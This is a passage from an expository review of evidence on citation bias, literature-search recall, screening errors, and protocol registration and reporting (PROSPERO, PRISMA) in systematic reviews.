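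An author with limited space can account for fifty trials by citing one systematic review. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Trends of Randomized Clinical Trials Citing Prior Systematic Reviews, 2007-2021*, measured how often authors do this. They chose 4,003 trials for which a Cochrane review on the same question had been available for at least two years. The share that cited a systematic review of any kind rose from 35.5% in 2007–08 to about 72% in 2020–21, although the later figure comes from only 102 trials. Over the whole period, 43.4% cited none.

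Industry-funded trials cited systematic reviews less often than trials with other external funding (45% against 64%). Jia and colleagues expected more citation in journals that explicitly require authors to cite a systematic review, but they found no clear effect after allowing for other differences between the trials, perhaps because the journals do not enforce the rule. Only 142 of the trials appeared in such journals, so they could have missed a modest effect. They also counted any citation, whatever its purpose, so mentioning a review in passing counted the same as designing the trial around it.

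### Pooled ratios and journal prestige

Other researchers start from the cited paper and count how many citations it receives. *Scientific citations favor positive results* (Duyx, Urlings and colleagues, 2017) pooled this kind of evidence in a systematic review of 52 studies. The review missed both of Gøtzsche's papers. Articles with statistically significant results received 1.6 times as many citations as other articles (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.8). Articles whose authors explicitly concluded that their results supported their hypothesis received 2.7 times as many as others (2.0 to 3.7). The evidence for selective citation was strongest in the biomedical sciences and weakest in the natural sciences.

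Citation counts are easy to collect, but they reflect a paper's visibility as well as the preferences of the authors who cite it. Jannot, Agoritsas and colleagues (2013) compared 458 articles on 89 medical questions and found that significant studies received 2.14 times as many citations as nonsignificant ones. After they adjusted for the journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite its articles, the ratio fell to 1.14, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.51, so there may be no bias.

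Whether to adjust for journal prestige depends on whether it is a confounder, meaning a common cause that makes two things go together even if neither affects the other. Nieminen, Rücker and colleagues (2007) treated it as one in *Statistically significant papers in psychiatry were cited more often than others*. Gøtzsche objects, as Jannot and colleagues recognised, that prestige is more likely a step between the result and the citation. A trial has its result before any journal accepts it. If prominent journals prefer significant results and researchers cite what they see in those journals, adjusting for prestige removes part of the effect that the analyst is trying to measure.

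Gøtzsche is right about the order of events, but trial size complicates the argument. A large trial is more likely to detect a real effect, more likely to get into a prominent journal, and more deserving of citation. Adjusting for journal prestige therefore also removes some confounding by size. The lower ratio is probably the better guide to whether authors prefer favourable trials, and the higher one to what readers will find if they follow the references. In the 1987 study, at least, prestige did not explain the selection, because the reports with a positive selection of references did not draw disproportionately on highly cited journals.

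Trial dates can mislead in the same way. In 1995 Brian Hutchison and colleagues examined eight reviews of pneumococcal vaccines, which protect against a common cause of pneumonia. Gøtzsche recounts that five of the reviews favoured unsupportive trials, two favoured supportive ones and one was even-handed. Overall, reviewers were twice as likely to cite an unsupportive trial as a supportive one. They may have been citing selectively against the vaccine, but a preference for recent trials would have produced the same pattern, because all seven trials in adults from before 1980 were supportive and six of the seven later ones were not. Comparing cited with available trials cannot show whether reviewers preferred certain results or something else associated with those results.

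Analysing individual citations is one way to separate the possible explanations for why papers are cited. In *Citation bias and other determinants of citation in biomedical research*, Urlings, Duyx and colleagues (2021) listed every citation that the papers on a question could have made to one another and recorded which were made. Analysts can use such data to test many explanations at once. The same group's earlier study of trans fats and cholesterol used 108 articles, which allows up to 5,778 pairs of citing and cited articles. In the six research areas of the 2021 study, a positive outcome and the standing of the authors and the journal were all associated with a higher chance of citation.

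Authors may also cite selectively for reasons other than supporting their own conclusion. *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon* (2025) compares the estimates of the social cost of carbon (the monetary damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide) that papers cite with those they leave out. Authors seem to prefer citing lower estimates, perhaps to make their own look more original, but the evidence is weak because the difference is significant only at the 10% level.

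*Citation Biases and Citation-Boosting Strategies*, a scoping review that Lund, Lie and colleagues presented at a 2025 congress on peer review, is the largest recent survey of the field. It maps 165 health science studies of what makes researchers cite a paper, without pooling their results. These studies contain 786 analyses. The factor studied was associated with more citations in 54.6% of the analyses, with fewer in 6.2%, and with no difference in 31.9%. In 81 of the studies, researchers advised readers on how to attract more citations, and in 77 they examined bias. Lund and colleagues suspect that publication bias has inflated the share of significant findings. If researchers who find no selective citation are less likely to publish, the pooled ratios of Duyx and colleagues are too high.

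## Audits of searching and screening: how many studies are missed

Systematic reviewers also miss studies, even when their protocol tells them to find everything. Gøtzsche investigated how Duyx and colleagues had missed his papers on arthritis drugs and dust mites, which both have "reference bias" in their titles. The protocol's planned search terms included `referenc* bias*`, where each asterisk stands for any ending. When he typed that term into PubMed in August 2021, he got both papers. Duyx and colleagues also said they had checked the reference lists of the studies they included, three of which cite the 1987 paper on arthritis drugs.

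Gøtzsche does not establish why the team omitted the two papers. The team may have searched a database that did not hold them, or rejected their titles during screening. It may also have left them out on purpose, because Gøtzsche counted reports with slanted reference lists, whereas the pooled ratios compare citations per article. For the same reason, including the papers would probably not have changed those ratios much.

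### How a search is built

A database search combines the concepts in the review's question. Searchers list the words that authors might use for each concept, join those words with OR, and then join the concepts with AND. For the migraine drug, a short PubMed query might be:

`("Migraine Disorders"[mesh] OR migrain*[tiab] OR "sick headache"[tiab]) AND (drugname[tiab] OR brandname[tiab]) AND (random*[tiab] OR placebo[tiab])`

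The tag "tiab" tells PubMed to search for a word in titles and abstracts. The tag "mesh" refers to Medical Subject Headings, a standard list of topics that indexers attach to Medline articles. PubMed automatically includes the narrower headings under the one in the query, such as migraine with aura, which librarians call exploding the heading. Searching by heading finds articles whose authors used unexpected words, while searching by free text finds recent articles that nobody has indexed yet.

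When a search joins three concepts with AND, an article must match all three, so each added concept can exclude relevant trials. If the search terms for each concept retrieve 95% of the relevant trials, and the misses are independent, the whole search retrieves 0.95³, or about 86%. Searchers therefore tend to leave out concepts that abstracts often don't mention, such as a particular outcome.

The searcher then translates the query for other databases, which use different headings and symbols. In medicine the usual additions are Embase, which requires a subscription, and CENTRAL, Cochrane's register of trials. Reviewers also search trial registers and check the reference lists of the papers they include.

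### Estimating how many studies nobody found

Testing a search on a set of known studies probably overstates its recall, because known studies are the easier ones to find. Capture-recapture, a method from ecology, estimates how many studies all the searches missed. Biologists net some fish, mark and release them, and then count how many fish in the next catch carry a mark.

Suppose that database A finds 60 relevant studies, database B finds 50, and 40 are in both. B has found 40 of A's 60, or two-thirds. If B finds two-thirds of all relevant studies, its 50 must be two-thirds of 75. The general formula is:

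estimated total = (found in A × found in B) ÷ found in both

If a search of one database finds 60 relevant studies, a search of another finds 50, and 40 studies appear in both, the estimated total number of relevant studies is (60 × 50) ÷ 40 = 75. Together the searches found 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 different studies, so their estimated recall is 70/75, or 93%.

Epidemiologists use the same formula to count people. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* uses it to estimate how many deaths are missing from both of two sets of records, and lists the conditions the formula requires. The two sources must be independent, meaning that a death's presence in one does not affect its chance of being in the other, and every death must have the same chance of being recorded.

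Literature databases meet neither condition. They cover many of the same journals, the same person usually writes both queries, and a large trial in a famous journal is easy to find anywhere. Suppose there are 100 relevant studies, 30 of them in journals that neither database covers, and that A finds 60 and B finds 50. If A and B were independent, they would share about 30 studies. They share 40 because their coverage overlaps, which lowers the formula's estimate of the total to 75 (60 × 50 / 40). The two searches find 70 studies between them, so recall looks like 93% when it is 70%. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* gives a similar warning about hospital records and recommends at least three sources, because nobody can measure the dependence between two sources without a third.

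With more sources, analysts need a statistical model of the overlaps, and the estimate depends heavily on which model they choose. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes how Rücker and colleagues applied two models to two finished reviews. For a review of blocked bile duct stents, the estimated number of missing articles was 82 (95% confidence interval 52 to 128) with a hand-selected model and 127 (86 to 186) with a computer-selected one. For a review of iron overload in sickle cell disease, the estimates were 140 and 188. A team can use such estimates to recognize that it has missed something, but not to establish that its search is complete.

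### What each database adds

Most audits therefore measure recall against the studies that a finished review included. Bramer, Rethlefsen and colleagues (2017) did this in *Optimal database combinations for literature searches in systematic reviews* for 58 reviews from a medical centre in Rotterdam. Bramer, an information specialist there, had run all the searches himself and saved the results from each database, so the team could see which searches had found each study. Earlier audits had mostly checked only whether a database contained each study, which a poor query could still miss.

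The 58 reviews included 1,746 references that at least one database search had found. Only one database had found 17% of them. Bramer and colleagues report how many each combination would have found and how many records a screener would have had to read for each one:

| Databases searched | References found (of 1,746) | Recall | Records per reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medline | 1,375 | 78.8% | 41 |
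| Embase | 1,500 | 85.9% | 57 |
| Embase and Medline | 1,621 | 92.8% | 62 |
| Embase, Medline and Google Scholar | 1,674 | 95.9% | 64 |
| Embase, Medline, Google Scholar and Web of Science | 1,716 | 98.3% | 73 |

Finding the last few references means retrieving many more records. Adding Google Scholar to Embase and Medline found 53 more references but brought in 5,890 more records, about 111 per reference, even though Bramer usually took only the first 200 Google Scholar results. Adding Web of Science, a database covering all the sciences, found another 42 references, at about 450 records per reference.

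Although overall recall was 92.8%, it also varied a lot between reviews. Embase and Medline together reached 95% recall in only about half of the 58 reviews. To estimate how often other reviews reach 95%, Bramer and colleagues took 200 recent reviews from PubMed, noted which databases each team had searched, and multiplied the share using each combination by its chance of reaching 95%. For example, 37% had relied on Embase and Medline, which reached 95% recall 47% of the time, so these reviews contributed 17 percentage points to a total of 40%. By this estimate, 60% of published reviews miss more than 5% of the relevant references because of their choice of databases alone.

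That estimate could be too optimistic, because it assumes that everyone searches as well as an experienced specialist and leaves out 84 included references that no database search had found. Counting them lowers the recall of the four databases from 98.3% to 94%. It could also be too pessimistic, because it counts a review that finds 14 of 15 studies as a failure. Most of the Rotterdam reviews also accepted many kinds of study, and randomised trials are easier to find. Embase, Medline and CENTRAL found everything in four of the five reviews limited to such trials. In the fifth, on meditation and relaxation, they found 9 of 11, and one of the two missing trials was in the *Indian Journal of Positive Psychology*.

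### Mistakes in the query

Even Cochrane reviewers often make errors in their searches. In *Errors in search strategies were identified by type and frequency* (2006), Sampson and McGowan had two librarians score the Medline searches of 63 Cochrane reviews. Fifty-seven of the searches (90.5%) contained at least one error, and 52 (82.5%) contained an error that could lower recall. The most common error was a missing subject heading, found in 44.4% of the searches. In 19%, the searcher had misused an operator such as AND or OR. The librarians set aside another 31 searches because the reviewers had not reported them in enough detail to check.

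Searches had not obviously improved twelve years later. Salvador-Oliván, Marco-Cuenca and Arquero-Avilés (2019), in *Errors in search strategies used in systematic reviews*, checked the PubMed searches of 137 reviews published in January 2018. They found errors in 92.7% and errors that affect recall in 78.1%. More than half of the searches lacked synonyms, and about half lacked variant word forms, such as plurals. The two teams used different lists of errors, so their totals are not strictly comparable.

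These audits counted errors in searches, not the studies missed because of them. A query without "sick headache" misses a migraine trial only if the trial's abstract has none of the query's other migraine terms and indexers have not given it the migraine heading. Salvador-Oliván and colleagues reran parts of some searches with and without the error, but they compared only the number of records and did not check how many of the extra ones were relevant. Sampson and McGowan want more peer review of searches, which seems sensible because a second librarian can read a query much faster than reviewers can screen its results.

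### Following references and asking colleagues

Planned searches work best for questions about treatments. Greenhalgh and Peacock (2005), in *Effectiveness and efficiency of search methods in systematic reviews of complex evidence*, cite an earlier finding that most high-quality trials in Cochrane reviews are in four standard databases, and that searching 26 more adds only 2.4%. Their own review examined how new ways of organising services spread through health care, a subject studied in 13 research traditions. They traced how they had found each of the 495 sources they cited.

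The database and hand searches in the protocol produced only 30% of the sources. The team found 51% by "snowballing" (following up a paper's references or looking for later papers that cite it) and 24% through what they or their colleagues already knew. These figures add up to more than 100%, evidently because some sources came by more than one route. Hand searching, or going through journals issue by issue, took a month and produced one useful paper every nine hours. Electronic searching produced one every 40 minutes, and tracking later citations produced one every 15 minutes. The team found five papers by chance, including a major systematic review that someone handed to a team member in a coffee queue.

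Greenhalgh and Peacock conclude that reviews of complex evidence cannot rely on planned searches alone. Their figures support that, but snowballing has a drawback that their audit could not detect. A reviewer who follows references finds the papers that other authors chose to cite. If those authors preferred favourable trials, as the arthritis and dust mite authors apparently did, the reviewer's sample will be biased in the same way. Gøtzsche warned in 1987 that readers who trace the literature on a drug through reference lists might get a biased sample. Asking colleagues has the same problem. A database search is less productive in a field like this one, but its results do not depend on who cites whom.

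### One screener or two

Screeners can wrongly exclude a relevant trial that the search has found. Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues (2020), in *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, measured this on Cochrane Crowd, a website where volunteers help sort research. After a training exercise, 280 participants each received up to 100 abstracts on either a drug topic or a public health topic. They made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts, about 12 per abstract. The team compared these decisions with those in two published systematic reviews.

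One person screening abstracts alone missed 13% of the relevant studies (recall 86.6%, 95% confidence interval 80.6% to 91.2%), while two people missed 3% (recall 97.5%, interval 95.1% to 98.8%). Two screeners also sent more irrelevant papers on to full-text reading, because together they correctly rejected only 68.7% of the irrelevant abstracts, compared with 79.2% for one screener. The broad migraine search returned 500 records, 18 of them relevant. At these rates, a lone screener would miss two or three of the 18 trials and send about 100 irrelevant papers on to full-text reading. A pair would miss about one trial in every two such reviews and send on about 150 irrelevant papers in each.

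Two screeners' mistakes are not entirely independent. If they were, and an abstract passed whenever either screener accepted it, a pair would miss 13.4% of 13.4%, or 1.8%. Pairs actually missed 2.5%, presumably because some abstracts are so badly written that nearly everyone misjudges them.

The trial randomised people to screening topics, not to working alone or in pairs, so its comparison of one screener with two comes from combining individual decisions afterwards. That is a reasonable method, although real pairs also discuss their disagreements. The published reviews used as the answer key may have contained mistakes.

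Less experienced reviewers miss more studies. Waffenschmidt et al. gathered four earlier evaluations containing 23 screenings by single reviewers, in which the median share of missed studies was 5%. The median was 3% for experienced reviewers and 13% for less experienced ones, one of whom missed 58% in one screening. Volunteers also had trouble with a subtler topic in *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, a review of computer-based training. They screened 10,198 records and picked out 109 (89%) of the 123 studies that the review team included. The team partly blamed its training module, which had only five practice records.

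Using a single screener is attractive because it is faster. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* puts the saving at about 60% of the screening time. The saving may exceed half because a single screener has no disagreements to settle. Some teams now use a language model as one of the screeners, which also raises the question of which studies it misses.

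Losses in searching and screening compound. If a search finds 93% of the studies and one screener keeps 87% of those, the review ends up with about 81%. The share can be much lower in rapid reviews, which skip some of the usual steps to save time. *Combining abbreviated literature searches with single-reviewer screening* compares rapid reviews with Cochrane reviews on three questions. For one question, the rapid reviews found all three of the studies Cochrane had included. For another, they found four to six out of 10, and the Cochrane authors would have been less certain of their conclusion with only those studies. For a public health question, they found eight to 10 out of 21, and two of the three rapid reviews had too little information to reach any conclusion.

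### Whether missed studies change the conclusion

A review can miss studies and still reach the right answer. In *Abbreviated literature searches were viable alternatives to comprehensive searches*, Nussbaumer-Streit, Klerings and colleagues (2018) picked 60 Cochrane reviews at random and repeated their searches in 14 shortened versions, using Medline, Embase and CENTRAL alone or together, with or without checking reference lists. Where a short search missed studies, they recalculated the meta-analysis and asked the Cochrane authors whether they would change their conclusion. They counted a short search as acceptable if, allowing for chance, it changed no more than 10% of conclusions.

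Whether the short searches were adequate depends on what counts as a changed conclusion. If a loss of certainty counts, none of them were. Searching Embase alone changed 27% of conclusions (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%), and searching all three databases plus reference lists still changed 8% (3% to 18%). If only reaching the opposite conclusion counts, searching one database was adequate when combined with either a second database or reference lists. That changed about 2% of conclusions (0% to 9%), or one review in 60. The paper's title reflects this more lenient standard.

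*Abbreviated and comprehensive literature searches* (Ewald, Klerings and colleagues, 2020) recalculated one meta-analysis from each of 47 of the same project's reviews. Depending on the search, the estimate was identical in 34% to 79% of cases. In half of the meta-analyses it did not change, and in three-quarters it changed by no more than a factor of 1.07. In 6% to 13%, it pointed in the opposite direction or too little data remained to calculate it. The reversals are less worrying than they sound because none of the reversed estimates was statistically significant, and an estimate that close to zero can easily change sign.

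The trials that a Medline search missed were smaller than the ones it found, with a median of 100 participants against 135, so they had less weight in the average. Some people will take these results as a reason to search less, but a reviewer cannot know in advance whether hers is the one review in eight that goes wrong. Ewald and colleagues also chose the outcome with the most trials in each review, and they expect short searches to do more harm to less prominent outcomes such as side effects. Nussbaumer-Streit and Gartlehner, who worked on both studies, still recommend full searches for decisions that need high certainty, even though they help lead Cochrane's methods group on rapid reviews.

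Both readings fit the data, but for selective citation it matters more whether the missed studies favour one side. The short searches did not favour either side. The median ratio between the short and full estimates was exactly 1, and the main loss was precision, with standard errors 2% to 6% larger on average. By contrast, most of the trials the migraine specialist omitted were unfavourable. A short search by fixed rules is usually much better than a selection by someone who knows the results.

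That holds only if the missing studies resemble the rest, and studies in other languages differ somewhat. *Direction and impact of language bias in meta-analyses of controlled trials* reports that trials in languages other than English were smaller, tended to be of lower quality, and showed effects 16% more beneficial on average. Excluding them changed the estimate by less than 5% in 29 of 50 meta-analyses, made the treatment look less beneficial in 16, and made it look more beneficial in five. An English-only review may therefore slightly underestimate a treatment's benefit, but it may be closer to the truth if the trials in other languages exaggerate the benefit because they are poorly done.

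Dobrescu, Nussbaumer and colleagues (2021), in *Restricting evidence syntheses of interventions to English-language publications*, reviewed the studies of this shortcut and judged it viable for most medical topics, but not for complementary medicine, where excluding publications in other languages seems to have a greater effect. The GRADE Working Group (2021) suggests this may be because more of the research in that field is in other languages.

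Grey literature consists of reports outside the journals, such as dissertations and company documents. It usually makes up a small part of a review and seldom changes the result, but when it does, the change can be large. One of the 47 meta-analyses that Ewald and colleagues recalculated measured how many patients dropped out because of side effects. Two of its five trials were unpublished, with data from the company that had sponsored them, and they carried 82.5% of the weight. None of the 14 short searches found these two trials, and without them the estimate changed by a factor of 1.8 to 2.4.

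## Plans compared with published reviews: PROSPERO and PRISMA

Weak searches mostly lose studies by accident, but reviewers can also bias a review that includes every study by choosing which outcomes to emphasize after seeing the results. Suppose the migraine reviewers planned to judge the drug by the number of attacks, but the 20 pooled trials show no effect on attacks and a significant fall in days off work. If they rewrite the review around days off work, every trial is still in it and every figure is correct. A reader can spot the switch only by comparing the review with the protocol.

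A full protocol leaves few decisions for later. *COSMOS-E*, a guide to reviewing observational studies of the causes of disease, recommends that it specify even how outcomes are defined and which analyses are planned. But an author can freely rewrite a protocol that nobody else has seen. Registering the protocol makes a dated copy public.

### The PROSPERO register

Cochrane publishes its authors' protocols in its own library, but other reviewers had no open register until February 2011, when the Centre for Reviews and Dissemination at the University of York opened PROSPERO. One of its aims, according to *PROSPERO's progress and activities 2012/13* (Booth, 2013), is to help researchers avoid repeating one another's reviews. Registration is free, and the review must have a health-related outcome. Booth, who helped develop the register, wrote in a later thesis that it was designed with 22 required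 items and 18 optional ones. According to *An assessment of the extent to which the contents of PROSPERO records meet…*, which compares the records with later guidelines, the PROSPERO record is the only public account of the plan for about 96% of non-Cochrane reviews.

PROSPERO published 359 records in its first year and 6,458 in November 2024 alone, about 215 a day, according to the University of York's *Number of systematic reviews registered in PROSPERO passes 300,000* (2025). Administrators used to check submissions. Since a relaunch in March 2025, described in the University of York's *A new and improved PROSPERO website has been launched!* (2025), the site has published each record automatically once all its authors have checked and approved it. Apparently, a record can now go public before anyone outside the team has read it.

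Authors can amend a record, and the site keeps the earlier versions with their dates. Just over two-thirds of records have more than one version. According to help text from before the relaunch, PROSPERO accepts changes to a review's end date "in good faith" and can withdraw a record whose authors have given incorrect information. The main safeguard is therefore the version history, which works only if somebody reads it.

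Somebody compared a review of face masks with its PROSPERO record. The authors had edited the record on 23 September 2022, after a journal had accepted the manuscript, and did not mention this in the article. They explained in a later *Correction* that the journal's reviewers had asked for several of the changes, including rewording the question and changing the search. An outside reviewer judged the amendments justified but thought the authors should have acknowledged them.

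A registration number alone also does not show whether a review was registered before its searches were run, or whether its record can be found by searching the register. *Clinical efficacy and safety of medicines procured through China's national volume-based procurement* was registered on 9 February 2026, two days after the searches filed with the registration were run. It was registered through PROSPERO's training route, so its record carries a watermark and does not appear in the register's search results, although anyone with the address can open it. The authors disclosed all this.

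### How many reviews change their plans

Before PROSPERO existed, Silagy and colleagues took the new Cochrane reviews from one issue of 2000 and found earlier protocols for 47 of them. In 43 of the 47, the authors had made a major change to at least one section, most often the methods, which changed in 32 reviews. Some teams had narrowed the types of patient they accepted or broadened the types of study, which would introduce bias if they already knew what those studies had found.

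Kirkham, Altman and Williamson (2010), in *Bias Due to Changes in Specified Outcomes during the Systematic Review Process*, compared only the outcomes in 288 new Cochrane reviews from 2006 and 2007 with those in the protocols, but they also asked authors the reasons for any changes. In 64 reviews (22%), the authors had added, dropped, promoted or demoted an outcome, and only four explained why. In 48, the change affected a primary outcome, one of the few results a review is chiefly about. Twenty-eight of those 48 teams could remember a reason. Eight of them had made the change after reading the trial results, and none had disclosed it.

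Later audits covered other kinds of review. Tricco, Cogo and colleagues (2016), in *A third of systematic reviews changed or did not specify the primary outcome*, compared 96 published reviews with their PROSPERO records. Koensgen, Rombey and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of non-Cochrane systematic reviews and their published protocols*, checked every part of the methods in 80 reviews with protocols from 2012 and 2013. Siebert, Caquelin and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the magnitude of changes from protocol to publication*, checked random samples of 97 Cochrane and 97 non-Cochrane reviews from 2018 for changes in patients, treatment, comparison, outcomes and types of study.

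| Audit | Reviews | What the auditors compared | Reviews with a change | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirkham and colleagues | 288 Cochrane | All outcomes | 22% | 4 of 64 reviews explained the change |
| Tricco and colleagues | 96 in PROSPERO | Primary outcomes | 32% | 1 of 31 reviews gave a reason |
| Koensgen and colleagues | 80 non-Cochrane | All methods | 92.5% | 10% of differences reported |
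| Siebert and colleagues | 97 Cochrane | Question and study types | 54.6% | 57% of changes reported |
| Siebert and colleagues | 97 in PROSPERO | Question and study types | 67.0% | 4% of changes reported |

The share of reviews found to depart from their plans depends heavily on how much the auditors compared. Koensgen and colleagues checked the most items and found the most changes, but rated a difference as major in only about half of the reviews. The conference poster *Inconsistencies are common between non-Cochrane systematic reviews and their protocols* made an even stricter comparison and found changes in all 39 of its reviews. The disclosure rates are more informative, and they show that authors outside Cochrane almost never report departing from their plans.

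Tricco and colleagues may have undercounted changes to primary outcomes, because they compared each review with the last version of its record before the authors marked the review as complete. If a team had already amended the record to match a new primary outcome, the two would agree. In 37 of the 96 reviews, the published article did not specify which outcome was primary, so Tricco and colleagues had to infer it from the title, the objectives or the seriousness of the outcome.

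### Whether the changes favour significant results

Changes to a plan bias a review if the authors made them because of the results. Kirkham and colleagues tested this by comparing meta-analyses of outcomes that authors had added or promoted with meta-analyses of unchanged outcomes. Of the 26 meta-analyses of added or promoted outcomes, 14 (54%) were statistically significant in favour of the treatment, compared with 67 of the 206 (33%) for unchanged outcomes. The ratio of the two shares is 1.66 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.49).

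This is suggestive but fragile. If the 26 had been significant as often as unchanged outcomes, eight or nine would have been, so the finding depends on five or six meta-analyses. Authors who favoured significant results would also be expected to demote non-significant ones, but demoted outcomes were significant about as often as the rest (4 of 13). Kirkham and colleagues also counted an outcome as promoted if the protocol had listed it without any ranking and the review then made it primary. That seems right, because an unranked list leaves authors free to choose the main result later. Of the 288 protocols, 84 did not rank their outcomes.

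The pooled evidence is weaker. Cochrane's *Bias due to selective inclusion and reporting of outcomes and analyses*, a 2014 review of such audits, combined four studies covering 485 Cochrane reviews and found that 38% of the reviews had changed at least one outcome (interval 23% to 54%). It could combine only two studies on whether these changes were linked to significance. Review authors were 1.43 times as likely to have added or promoted an outcome when its result was significant, but the interval runs from 0.71 to 2.85. They were also 1.26 times as likely to have demoted an outcome when it was significant (interval 0.60 to 2.62), the opposite of what bias would produce. Tricco and colleagues got a ratio of 2.14 for additions and promotions, but their interval, 0.53 to 8.63, is wide enough to allow a large effect in either direction.

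All three estimates for added and promoted outcomes lean towards significant results, but the estimate of 1.43 probably includes Kirkham's data, so the three are not fully independent. Reviewers may well moderately favour significant outcomes, but the audits were too small to establish this, and most of the later ones did not test for it.

There is firmer evidence of bias in the abstract, the only part that many doctors read. In a study of 182 reviews that the 2014 review describes, authors were 2.66 times as likely to report a primary outcome completely in the abstract if it was significant (interval 1.81 to 3.90). The 2014 review found no research on a subtler kind of selection. A single trial might measure pain on three scales on four dates, giving 12 results, and a reviewer could take whichever looks best without departing from a protocol that names only "pain".

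### Reasonable changes

Most of the 28 review teams that explained their changes to Kirkham and colleagues had respectable reasons. Seven had followed the advice of editors or peer reviewers, and seven had realised that an outcome was important before they read the trial results. Two had found no results for the outcome they had planned. In four cases, new authors with their own views about what mattered had taken over the review 27 to 99 months after the protocol appeared.

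A long gap between plan and review makes some change likely. In Siebert's samples, Cochrane teams took an average of 41 months from protocol to publication, and other teams took 22. Trials published in the meantime may reveal an unexpected side effect, and leaving it out because it was not in the plan would serve patients badly. The Cochrane handbook accepts that an outcome's importance may become clear only after reviewers have written the protocol. COSMOS-E lets reviewers adapt the plan to the number and type of studies they find, but not to the studies' results.

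Some amendments improve a review. In *Adherence to Protocol Registration Among Systematic Reviews on Photobiomodulation*, Santos, Lopes and colleagues (2026) compared 129 reviews of this low-power light treatment with their registered protocols. Twenty-nine reviews had departed from their protocols, 14 of them simply by searching more databases than planned. Only six had made a major change, such as altering the outcomes. The poster on 39 reviews reports a less favourable result, with changes improving only one review, but it groups changes that made a review worse with those whose effect was unclear.

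When a review departs from its registered plan, the timing of the change matters more than its size. *Effect Modification by Acute Coronary Syndrome Prevalence on Non-Invasive Ventilation Efficacy* was originally planned as a review of breathing support for patients having one procedure after a heart attack. A preliminary search found three studies, too few to pool. The authors widened the question before they began formal screening, amended the PROSPERO record before they extracted any data, and reported the change in the article, which is close to ideal for an amendment. They also planned to search Web of Science and Scopus but did not, and their justification for this is less convincing. They argued that the other databases were enough because Medline or CENTRAL held all 14 trials they included, but a trial indexed only in Scopus could not have been among those 14.

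A team that has changed its analysis can also run the planned version and report both results. *Clinical research on homeopathic preparations*, a 2026 template for a series of reviews, commits its authors to exploring the effect of their deviations in this way where possible. Readers can then see whether the change mattered, which tells them more than an explanation would.

### Protocols written after the results are out

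Registration protects trials better than it protects reviews. Researchers who register a trial on time have not yet treated anyone, so they cannot know its results, but an expert on a review team may already know the results of the trials under review. The migraine specialist could name days off work as his primary outcome from the start because he remembers that the trials had good results on it. If he then followed his protocol exactly, the audits above would find nothing wrong.

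PROSPERO's timing rules used to make this easier. *The nuts and bolts of PROSPERO*, an early account of the register, recommends registering before formal screening, but PROSPERO then allowed registration until reviewers had finished extracting data, when they had already recorded every result. Reviewers must now register before they begin extraction, according to *Enhancing the quality of systematic reviews and meta-analyses*. This is an improvement, although reviewers who have screened the full text of the trials already have a fair idea of the results. Of the 129 registered reviews that Santos and colleagues checked, 88 had registered before starting.

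Authors can also change the plan at the end to match the article. *Robot‐Assisted Upper‐Limb Rehabilitation After Stroke* had its PROSPERO record updated in February 2026 to match the final manuscript. Its authors were unusually frank about this, writing that they had not changed the main outcomes or analyses and warning readers not to treat the record as fully prospective.

Reviewers can reduce the problem by using outcomes that others have chosen. For many conditions, researchers have agreed on core outcome sets, short lists of what every trial should measure, and Tricco and colleagues recommend that reviewers consult them. A specialist who has to use the agreed list cannot choose outcomes based on results he remembers. He could still shape the result through the choice of patients or doses, and even a protocol that a team follows exactly leaves some decisions about data and statistics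 open.

### From QUOROM to PRISMA 2020

A protocol records what reviewers planned to do, but readers also need to know what they did. In 1999 a group led by the epidemiologist David Moher published QUOROM (Quality of Reporting of Meta-analyses), a checklist and flow diagram for meta-analyses of randomised trials. PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses) replaced it in 2009. In an article explaining the new checklist, Liberati (2009) wrote that Medline was adding at least 2,500 English-language reviews a year.

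PRISMA covers reviews whether or not they pool their results. It also introduced an item requiring authors to state whether a protocol existed and where to find it. The 2020 version, published in 2021, is more demanding. It requires the full search for every database, while the 2009 checklist required it for only one. Authors must also say whether others can get their data and analysis code, and describe any automation tools they used.

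The flow diagram accounts for every record between the search and the final list. Santos and colleagues, who searched for reviews of light therapy much as a reviewer searches for trials, report these numbers:

1. Searches of two databases returned 1,248 records.
2. The team removed 148 duplicates, leaving 1,100 to screen.
3. Two people read the titles and abstracts and excluded 809, leaving 291.
4. The team read these 291 in full and excluded six, because they covered laboratory or animal experiments. That left 285.

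Each number should equal the one before it minus the exclusions, so a reader can check the sums in a minute. Readers can also compare the 285 with the reviews in the tables to see whether any are missing. PRISMA requires authors to give reasons for exclusions only at the full-text stage, which here means six records out of 815. Anyone who wanted to leave out an unwelcome study would do it while screening titles, where the main protection is the second screener. The diagram also begins with the records the search returned, so it does not show studies the search missed.

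Two PRISMA extensions cover parts of the process in more detail. PRISMA-P (2015) is a 17-item checklist for protocols. Koensgen and colleagues used its methods items to compare reviews with their plans. PRISMA-S (2021) has 16 items on searching. Authors who follow it name each database and its platform, copy in the exact search, give the date they last ran it, and say whether another searcher reviewed it. With those details, Sampson and McGowan could have checked the 31 Cochrane searches they had to set aside.

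### Endorsing a checklist and enforcing it

Many journals endorse PRISMA in their instructions to authors, but it is hard to test whether this helps. Journals that endorse a checklist may also attract more careful authors, and articles published after the endorsement may be better than earlier ones because the whole field improved. Such trends can be large. Among reviews of light therapy, none from before 2015 reported a registered protocol, but more than 70% of those from 2024 and 2025 did.

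Authors' claims to have followed PRISMA are poor evidence that they registered or published a protocol. Santos and colleagues cite a study of ten prominent general medical journals in which 21% of all reviews had a registered or published protocol, compared with 22% of reviews whose authors claimed to follow PRISMA. Authors who had no protocol may still have complied with PRISMA, since a team can satisfy the item on registration by stating that it did not register.

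Journals can also require registration. *Methodological Rigor and Integrity of Systematic Reviews and Meta‐Analyses From Nursing‐Affiliated Institutions*, an audit of 38 North African nursing reviews, found ten in journals that required a PROSPERO record and 19 whose authors reported having one. At least nine teams had therefore registered without being required to. But two reviews gave the wrong registration number, and one team had used the registration of a different review by researchers in another country, so evidently no editor had looked the numbers up.

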